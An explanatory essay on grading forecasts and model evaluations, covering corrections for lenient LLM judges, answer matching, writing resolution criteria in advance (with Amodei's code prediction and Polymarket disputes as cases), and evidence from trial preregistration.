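A grader with s = 0.95 and r = 0.40 gives a model that answers half the questions correctly a score of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 77.5%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% gets 81%. The ten-point gap between them shrinks to 3.5 points because the grader multiplies every difference by s + r − 1, which here is 0.35. Putting 77.5% into the formula gives (0.775 − 0.60) / 0.35, or 50%, the first model's true accuracy.

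This grader would give 60% to a model that got everything wrong and 95% to one that got everything right. It overstates true accuracy below about 92% and understates it above that. A lenient grader therefore inflates weak models' scores the most and makes progress look slower than it is. A single pass is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, since correct answers are only about 1.6 times (0.95 / 0.60) as likely to pass as wrong ones.

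### When the correction becomes unstable

The formula divides by s + r − 1, so it becomes unstable as that number approaches zero. At zero, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct. If s = 0.95 and r = 0.10, the divisor is 0.05, and a one-point change in the observed score changes the corrected score by 20 points.

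Small errors in measuring s and r also distort the corrected score. In the example with a true accuracy of 50%, a researcher who estimates r at 0.35 instead of 0.40 gets a corrected score of 42%, and one who estimates it at 0.45 gets 56%.

Measuring s and r requires human labels for some answers. In this example, labelling 100 correct and 100 wrong answers would leave a margin of error of about 15 points either way, according to the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, even if the model grader then marked an unlimited number of answers. Labelling 200 of the model's answers at random and ignoring the grader would leave a margin of about seven points. Lee and colleagues also tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the human labels directly. On another benchmark,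 AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction becomes much more attractive if researchers can measure s and r once and reuse them for many models. That works only if the grader is equally good at judging each model's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where it wasn't. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, graded them. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The value of s + r − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

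| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with one shared s and r | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate s and r | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction made the error much worse and gave the wrong sign with apparent confidence. Measuring s and r separately removed the false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Another method starts from the accuracy in a human-labelled sample and uses the grader's verdicts only to refine it. This put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler advises researchers to report s, r and s + r − 1 with their margins of error, to check whether these values differ between models, and to weaken their claims when the values are poor.

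The formula can also give impossible answers when matches are rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs and only three of 94 dissimilar ones. Even with a grader this good, 3.2% of pairs would pass if none were similar. If the model accepts a smaller share than that, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers set to zero. If the model accepted 5% of pairs, the corrected figure would be about 2.2%, and more than half of the accepted pairs would be false matches.

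### Wrong answers with good explanations

A grader's error rates can also change with how an answer is written. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models as graders on 180 questions about images such as charts and medical scans. Each question came with one answer, and 84 of the answers were correct and 96 wrong. The graders saw the image but no reference answer. They judged each answer alone, then with a short justification, and then with the step-by-step reasoning that had produced it.

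The table gives the averages for the 14 graders. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two and the numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| | Answer alone | With a justification | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (s) | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% |
| Wrong answers rejected (r) | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Verdicts that were right | 58% | 57% | 56% |
| Share of answers accepted (46.7% were correct) | 67% | 78% | 79% |

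Explanations raised the apparent accuracy of the answers by about 12 points, though the answers themselves were the same. The graders' accuracy fell by less than two points, because they accepted more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Anyone who tracked only the graders' overall accuracy would have missed the change. The correction formula would also give the wrong result if researchers had measured s and r on answers without explanations.

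Specific support for an answer made the graders more lenient. Generic filler instead made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and reasoning from a different question made them much more likely to. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, worked no better than an ordinary justification. When an explanation was included, graders accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had rated "definitely incorrect" without one.

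The graders answered only 52% of these questions correctly themselves. On an easier set, where they averaged 93%, persuasive explanations still reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations.

Telling ten of the graders to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter, and having them first answer the question themselves increased it by about an eighth. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one model to a loss of one point for another, so a researcher would need to test it on the grader they plan to use.

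### A strict rule that rewarded quoting

When a language model grades by writing comments instead of giving a verdict, testing it requires a rule for matching its comments to known errors. Kumar and colleagues took answers in which people had marked every error and had a model look for the errors, with and without the source passages. Under their generous rule, a small language model decided whether each complaint referred to a marked error. Under their strict rule, a complaint counted if it quoted text that overlapped with the marked error.

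| Matching rule | Errors found without the source | Errors found with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65% | 91% |
| Strict | 95% | 92% |

Giving the model the source makes a large difference under the generous rule and none under the strict one. A mechanical rule like the strict one can be easy to apply consistently, but this one counted the wrong thing. Without the source, the model quoted heavily and got credit for quoting a passage without saying what was wrong with it, so the strict rule was the more lenient of the two here.

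Kumar and colleagues tested the generous rule with decoys, pairing each set of complaints with a marked error from a different answer. The matching model accepted three of 300 such pairs, and none of 298 in a collection of news summaries, so its chance match rate was at most about 1%. These decoys were easy to reject, and a complaint that picks out the right sentence for the wrong reason would be a harder test. No person checked the matches, but another model redid the matching on the news summaries. Its match rates were about 20 percentage points lower both with and without the source, so the comparison between the two conditions seems more reliable than either percentage.

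### Short questions with a known answer

Model graders do much better when they only have to compare an answer with a short, specific reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues call this answer matching in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). The model under test answers a question without seeing any options, and a grader then decides whether its answer means the same as the reference.

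They compared the methods on difficult problems from MATH, a set of math questions whose answers a program can check. Without reference answers, DeepSeek V3's grades agreed with the program's only moderately (Scott's π of 0.72). With them, the grades agreed almost perfectly (0.98). Even the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, several hundred times smaller, reached 0.97 with reference answers. Results from a multiple-choice version of the test had an agreement of only 0.26, mostly because models could pick out correct answers that they had failed to produce.

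Chandak and colleagues also had people mark answers to general knowledge and science questions. Recent models with a reference answer again agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. The researchers had removed questions too vague to have a single correct answer, so the result does not cover such questions. They note that answer matching would have looked much less convincing two years earlier.

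The remaining errors tend to be strict ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders with reference answers wrongly accepted five of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references did not list every correct answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the official answers. People judged 72% of GPT-4o's answers correct. The grader accepted only 62% because it rejected some accurate answers that lacked detail.

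The table compares error rates from four of these studies. The rates for GPT-4 Turbo come from Thakur and colleagues' estimate of how the model graded when it was uncertain.

| Grader and task | Reference answer | s | r | s + r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model, programming feedback (Jain and colleagues) | No | 96% | 25% | 0.21 |
| Average of 14 models, images (Cai and colleagues) | No | 77% | 42% | 0.19 |
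| GPT-4 Turbo, trivia (Thakur and colleagues) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Model grader, legal questions (*Beyond Case Law*) | Yes | 85% | 97% | 0.82 |

The tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the reference answers. The test with DeepSeek V3 is better evidence of their effect, because the same model graded the same responses with and without reference answers.

A grader that follows its reference also repeats the reference's mistakes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave models deliberately false solutions to use in marking physics answers. The models could still tell better answers from worse ones to some extent, but they gave almost no marks to some correct answers because these disagreed with the false solution. Gemini 3 Pro's marks correlated with human marks at 0.85 when it had no solution and at 0.74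 when it had a false one.

A correct reference can also do harm if many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a grader a news article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that pointed to a real error, but that adding a good summary of the article removed 82% of the improvement. Checking an answer directly is also sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for any network containing a loop. Finding a loop in the answer is simple, but deciding whether a large network has the same structure as the reference can be very hard.

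### Where people disagree

All these error rates are calculated as if human verdicts were correct, which is reasonable only if people agree. On Thakur and colleagues' trivia questions, three people each agreed with the majority of the three 98.5% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority, but it leaves little doubt about which answers were right. Two people who marked the legal answers in *Beyond Case Law*, with the official answers and relevant documents in front of them, also agreed closely. Their kappa, which like π corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88.

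People agree less when they have to judge how good a longer answer is. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had three people score a university chatbot's answers to 43 questions from zero to two. All three gave the same score for correctness on only 55.8% of the answers, even though each question had a reference answer. They were unanimous 89.7% of the time on the narrower question of whether the university's documents supported the chatbot's answer.

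GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, giving them an average of 1.44 for correctness, compared with 1.24 from the three people. The people's individual averages ranged from 1.14 to 1.30, so part of that gap is within ordinary human disagreement, but the model was more lenient than any of them.

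## Rules for fixing resolution criteria in advance

Anyone who makes a prediction can settle most later arguments about it in advance, though this takes some time and makes the wording duller. The rules below are in the order a writer would need them.

### Describing the claim

The criteria should first define the event. If the claim concerns a quantity, they should also give the unit and threshold, because a word like Ballmer's "significant" lets a grader pick the threshold later. When an event is hard to define directly, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking about a specific sign of it instead. For example, a writer can ask whether China or Taiwan will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, rather than whether they will go to war, since "missile" is much easier to define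 than "war". But most people might call a naval blockade a war even if nobody fired a missile, so the writer should present the answer as one about missiles.

The criteria should then state which people, companies, places or versions the claim covers and how many attempts are allowed. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Alexander's image bet specified ten pictures per prompt, so everyone could see how generous that allowance was.

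Each question needs a deadline, so that a prediction can't just say "soon" and a late one can't count as "essentially correct," as some of Kurzweil's did. The deadline needs a time zone, and the question needs a start date so that earlier events can't count. If a government will publish December's figure in February, the question writer should say whether the grader will wait for it.

The next rule is to name the source that will settle the question, check that it publishes the figure, and name a second source in case the first one stops. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) covers 529,408 markets on the betting site Polymarket. People formally challenged the outcomes of 1,634 of them, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.15% for markets that relied on an official sports source and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source. After adjustment for topic and date, the odds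 of a dispute were about five times as high with no identifiable source as with an automatic data feed. Some of that gap may exist because vague subjects have no good source to name.

### Preparing for hard cases

Edge cases are results close to the line between yes and no. In late 2025 traders had bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform that year, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). The company opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether it was now "live". A sentence in the criteria saying whether test versions counted would have settled this. A writer can find such cases by asking someone who wants a yes and someone who wants a no to describe the closest result they would argue about.

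Mahrous found that markets with a clause about edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute as those without one, probably because writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with these clauses, those covering more cases had fewer disputes. But the odds of a dispute were 23% higher for each extra school grade of reading difficulty, so it is probably better to cover a few likely cases in plain words than a page of unlikely ones.

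A question's wording can also conflict with its purpose. For example, an AI system gave answers to some of Erdős's questions that were correct as worded but didn't address what he meant to ask. A sensible default is to follow the wording where it is clear and use a stated purpose only where it isn't, because forecasters can only guess how someone will later interpret the purpose. For an open mathematical problem, the purpose should come first, since nobody wants a trivial answer. Experts then need to agree on the intended version before they see a proof.

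Some questions have to be voided, for example if the source meant to settle them closes or the condition of a conditional forecast never occurs. The list of reasons for voiding should be short, because Tetlock's experts were quick to decide afterwards that their conditions had not been met. Voided questions should also stay in the published record. A forecaster with five hits and five misses who gets three of the misses voided raises their hit rate from 50% to 71%.

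Partial credit needs a fixed scale that applies to everyone. Without one, the State of AI Report's ten predictions from 2025 could score anything from 20% to 70%. Grading each part of a claim separately is often simpler, as is publishing the measured quantity so that readers can see how far off the claim was.

### Choosing graders and checking them

Whoever writes the criteria should name the graders in advance and exclude anyone who would gain from a particular verdict. Graders have to know the outcome, but they seldom need to know who made the prediction or how confident that person was. The raters who judged old intelligence forecasts did so without knowing either. If the grader is an AI model, it also needs a reference answer, and someone has to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones.

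A forecaster should add every claim to a public, dated list when making it, and a laboratory should list every test it runs, so that readers can tell whether a success like Co-Scientist's was one of two tests or one of fifty. Anyone who needs secrecy can publish an encrypted copy first and the key later, much as the First Proof mathematicians encrypted their answers.

If a grader has to judge resemblance, as with remote viewing or research ideas, the test needs many plausible decoys, such as real events from another year. A grader who accepts one wrong match in ten will still reject 30 decoys in a row about 4% of the time, so even if the grader rejects all 30, the chance match rate could be as high as about 10%. If the grader rejects 300 out of 300, the rate could be as high as about 1%. A question about a published number doesn't need decoys, though it helps to know what other forecasters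 expected.

Two graders should work separately and report how often they disagreed and who decided those cases. Their agreement means less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolve 1,499 questions. The two copies with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, but each disagreed with the third copy, which had different instructions, on at least 100.

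### "90% of the code" as a resolvable question

Amodei could have published the following on 10 March 2025, the day he made his prediction:

- **Question:** Will AI have written at least 90% of the lines of code that Anthropic merges between 12 August and 10 September 2025 (UTC)?
- **Code:** Count every non-blank line added to a code base that more than one employee uses. Leave out data, copied outside software and anything that models write during their own training.
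- **Authorship:** AI wrote a line if a model produced it and nobody changed it before the merge.
- **Source:** Anthropic publishes a count and its method by 31 October 2025. If it doesn't, two outside engineers, named today, each classify the same 400 merged lines, drawn at random from 400 different changes, and a third settles any disagreements.
- **Purpose:** The aim is to learn who writes the code that the company keeps. Clear wording prevails over this aim.
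- **Void:** The question is void only if Anthropic stops developing software before 10 September. If the company withholds both the count and the sample, the record will show "not demonstrated", which does not count as a hit.
- **Credit:** There is no rounding and no partial credit, but the measured share will be public.
- **Probability:** Amodei states how likely he thinks a yes is.

The dates come from his "three to six months". He described a lasting state, so measuring over 30 days is fairer than measuring on a single day, when one large merge could distort the result.

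Limiting the scope to Anthropic is the biggest concession, but nobody can count all code. When The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction in autumn 2025, Claude drew on industry surveys to estimate that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. Such estimates are too rough to settle a close result. The narrower question can be answered exactly, but the answer is much weaker evidence about employment, which Amodei's audience had asked about.

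A company-wide average also keeps anyone from choosing the most enthusiastic user as evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months, but that describes only one engineer.

Redwood Research judged the prediction by a slightly different rule. It wanted to count code from the kind of work that employees do or "might otherwise have done", ideally including code that they never merge. This is closer to what matters, but two graders could easily disagree about what employees might have done, whereas a record of merged code already exists. The rule on edited lines is strict, and a writer could reasonably choose a looser one, as long as they chose it before counting.

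The clause about withheld data is there because the forecaster's own company holds the evidence. If the question were void whenever the data was missing, the company could avoid a miss by publishing nothing. When the true share is 90%, a sample of 400 lines has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 90% from Redwood's estimate of 50%, but not from 89%.

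In the same Council on Foreign Relations interview, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within about two to four years. He gave no probability for his twelve-month prediction about code, which needs one even more because he said only that it "may" happen. That prediction could become a second question with a threshold of 99% and a stated probability.

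### Claims that never had criteria

It is too late to write criteria for an old claim, but a grader can still limit the harm. Before looking up the evidence, the grader lists the meanings a reasonable listener could have taken from the claim, using the original context and what people wrote at the time, and marks the most natural one. The grader then looks up the evidence, grades every reading and publishes all the verdicts, including "no figure". A grader who already knows the outcome can ask someone who doesn't to draw up the list.

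Such a list helps explain why people arguing about Amodei's prediction were judging different claims. Claude gave it an F as a claim about all code, while Amodei defended it with figures from Anthropic.

When a claim has several possible readings, a fair summary gives the verdict on the most natural one first and then says which others differ. If graders can't agree on the most natural reading, they should call the claim unresolved. They shouldn't use the share of readings that come out true as a score, because anyone can raise it by adding easy readings. A longer list also makes it more likely that at least one reading will be true. Stating what new evidence would change each verdict also helps, so that a later revision doesn't look like a change of rules.

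### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine offers some evidence that fixing the measure of success in advance changes results. In a clinical trial, this measure is called the primary outcome. A trial that records deaths, strokes, blood pressure and cholesterol has several chances to find a benefit, and researchers who choose the primary outcome afterwards can pick whichever measure improved.

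Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered before publication. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, which required them to declare their primary outcome.

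| Result on the primary outcome | Before 2000, unregistered | From 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their measure afterwards, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials (48–56%) could have reported a success, depending on whether the 12 include the two real successes. That range is close to the earlier 57%.

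Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. They ruled out a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed. They also doubted that researchers had run out of good drugs to test, since nearly all the treatments had been studied before. But they accepted that routine care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit.

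The list of trials suggests that a change in outcomes also explains part of the fall in successes. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials used a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, compared with four of the 25 later ones. Such measures are easier to shift than death rates. But this can't explain most of the fall, because among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still dropped from seven of 14 to one of 21.

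Twelve of the registered trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry, so they can't have registered before they began. They still declared an outcome before publishing, but the study is weaker evidence for declaring one at the start.

### Psychology papers accepted before the results

A registered report is a stronger commitment because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

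Two processes could produce this gap, and they call for different remedies. Researchers may adjust their hypotheses or analyses until something works, which fixed criteria would prevent. Or they may test honestly but leave the failures unpublished, in which case readers need to know how many studies were run. Scheel lists both among the likely causes in *Positive result rates in psychology*. If ordinary studies also succeeded 44% of the time and every success was published, unpublished failures alone could explain the gap only if journals published about 3% of the failures.

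Some of the 52-point gap could also come from differences in the hypotheses the two groups of papers tested. A researcher who expects a hypothesis to fail has more reason to seek a promise of publication first, and people who want to recheck a doubtful finding may prefer the format too.

Posting a plan without such a promise seems to do less. When researchers compared 193 psychology studies preregistered this way with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results, though they did have larger samples. Journals can still reject negative results, and a posted plan restrains authors only if somebody compares it with the finished paper.

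### Questions that language models write and resolve

Writing good criteria takes expert time, so Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch tried to automate it. They gave language models 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts as starting points. One agent with web access drafted rough questions, and another added definitions, dates and sources. Separate agents then checked whether each question was worth forecasting, whether it was ambiguous and whether a model could resolve it. A question had to get the top rating on all three. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

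Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions. They accepted 112, called 25 trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. In January 2026 the three Gemini agents resolved the full set, with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

To measure the errors, one expert carefully resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand. The expert found that three should be void and that the system had resolved four incorrectly. Two of those four had the wrong answer, and the other two should have been void. The paper's estimates are slightly higher than 3% and 4% because the method in effect adds one good and one bad result to each sample:

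(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9% of questions void

(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9% of resolutions wrong

The first rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, and the second from 1.6% to 9.8%. Bosse and colleagues compare the first figure with a rate of about 8% for Metaculus questions, which people write. The comparison is encouraging, but 8% is within the first range, and the two sets of questions covered different subjects. Because the study used only one expert, it also can't show how often two careful people would disagree about these questions.

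All three void questions failed because of missing data. A US government shutdown stopped one source from collecting it, and the sources named in the other two questions didn't publish the required figure. The system identified only one of the three as void. The Gemini agents on their own would have voided none of the 1,499 questions, so a model that resolves questions needs a check against answering too readily.

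The system also had trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, such as additions to an American sanctions list. Finding no news of an event is poor evidence that it didn't happen if no newspaper would have covered it. Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average, or about 325 hours for the full set, so automation is attractive even with an error rate of around 5%. For a single question with a lot of money at stake, 13 minutes is a small amount of time to spend.

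### Did Zelensky wear a suit?

A 2025 Polymarket question followed several of the rules above and still ended in a bitter dispute. It asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, would wear a suit before July. The text, copied on Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?*, required an authentic photograph or video, taken and released between 22 May and 30 June, Eastern Time. It gave the source as "a consensus of credible reporting" but did not define "suit".

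On 24 June Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and trousers. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* says they appeared to be cut from the same fabric but had a less traditional shape than Western tailoring. Several headlines called the outfit a suit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that a community-run Polymarket account did too.

Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a system in which holders of its digital tokens vote on the answer. They voted three times, each time with more than 92% of the voting power against a yes. The market closed as a no on 8 July after $242 million of trading, as Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* recounts.

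| What "wearing a suit" could mean | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Many news outlets called the outfit a suit | Probably yes |
| A jacket and trousers in matching cloth | Probably yes |
| A conventional business suit with a tie | No |
| The standard voters had applied to a similar outfit in May | No |
| A sign that Zelensky considered the war over | No |

The last reading comes from the market's background. In February Zelensky had said he would wear a *kostium* after the war, a Ukrainian word that can mean a business suit, a uniform or a matching outfit. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* describes the market as essentially a bet on peace. Traders who knew this history and the May ruling had good reason to expect a no, and the price of a yes stayed below 20 cents on the dollar in the final days. But the rule and the headlines alone gave newcomers good reason to expect a yes.

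The rule's named source, a "consensus of credible reporting", added to the ambiguity. That source works for an election, which every newspaper reports as a fact. But fashion writers and war correspondents may use "suit" loosely, and the rule did not say how many outlets made a consensus or whether a passing description counted. Some traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, which a founder of UMA denied. The size of the majority doesn't show who is right, because votes are weighted by tokens and 93% of the tokens may belong to far fewer than 93% of the voters.

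Orrery's later market, *Zelenskyy wears a suit and tie during next Trump meeting?*, had a better-worded rule. It required a jacket, trousers, dress shirt and necktie, and linked to a photograph of Zelenskyy's earlier formal military clothing as an example that would not qualify.

Better wording can't help if the graders ignore it. A March 2025 market with about $7 million of trading was on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. It paid out as a yes although the two countries had reached no qualifying agreement, according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. They note that the UMA voters who grade the market can hold bets on the outcome, and that nobody independent reviews the vote. They propose a second review that could take away the deposits of people who voted for a false answer. However, more than half of the challenges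 they studied arose because someone had proposed an answer before the date in the rules.

Language models might serve as a cheap second opinion. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best one agreed with UMA's final ruling 89.6% of the time. The models were told to search only for information from before the ruling, but such instructions often fail, so some may have found the ruling. Agreement with UMA is also a poor measure of accuracy if UMA was sometimes wrong.

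The same researchers found that models given only the rules could barely predict which questions would end in a dispute. The best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that wording does not play a decisive role. Mahrous's statistical model, which used far more markets and was also given details such as the type of source, ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. But reviewing the 5% of markets it rated riskiest would catch only 27% of the disputes. Careful wording probably lowers the risk of a dispute, but a writer can't foresee every ambiguous case.

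### Do strict criteria reward the wrong claims?

Forecasters who know they will be graded strictly can protect their record by predicting only small, safe things. Strict grading can therefore reward the less useful forecaster. Someone who correctly sees that AI will transform programming, but not when or how, may score worse than someone who predicts that a software company will release its usual spring update.

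One rule is to score forecasters by how many more hits they get than would be expected by chance, rather than by their share of hits. Suppose one forecaster makes 20 claims that each had a 95% chance of coming true, and gets 19 right. Another makes ten claims that each had a 10% chance, and gets four right. The expected number of hits is 19 for the first forecaster and one for the second, so only the second did better than chance, by three hits. This method requires an estimate of each claim's probability that does not come from the forecaster, such as a market price or the predictions of a comparison group.

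A forecaster can also turn a general view into several specific questions. Someone who expects AI to transform programming could predict the share of merged code that AI will write, the length of task it will be able to finish alone and the number of programmers that large companies will employ. If most of these predictions come true, they support the general view, although they are not independent and the forecaster could choose the easiest ones. Letting a critic write half the questions would limit that choice.

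These replies don't fully meet the objection, because what people can measure often matters less than what they want to know. Redwood, for example, doubted that the share of code written by AI says much about productivity. It guessed that engineers at Anthropic would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Even a perfectly worded question about merged lines would not measure the gain in productivity. Redwood would rather see predictions about which tasks AI can do alone and how much it speeds up engineers, but those are harder to resolve.

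The automated questions also favour what is easy to check. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that a model could almost certainly resolve within about three months. The largest category was regulatory and policy actions. They acknowledge that the set leans towards current affairs rather than science or technology, so a forecaster with deep knowledge of where a technology is heading would have had little chance to show it.

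Harsh grading may also discourage people from making checkable predictions. Redwood worried that its own criticism of Amodei would have this effect, and promised to praise executives who make specific short-term predictions and admit when those predictions fail. Graders can also encourage specific predictions by listing vague claims as "not gradable" beside other people's hits and misses, so that readers don't mistake a pundit who avoids specifics for one who makes no errors.
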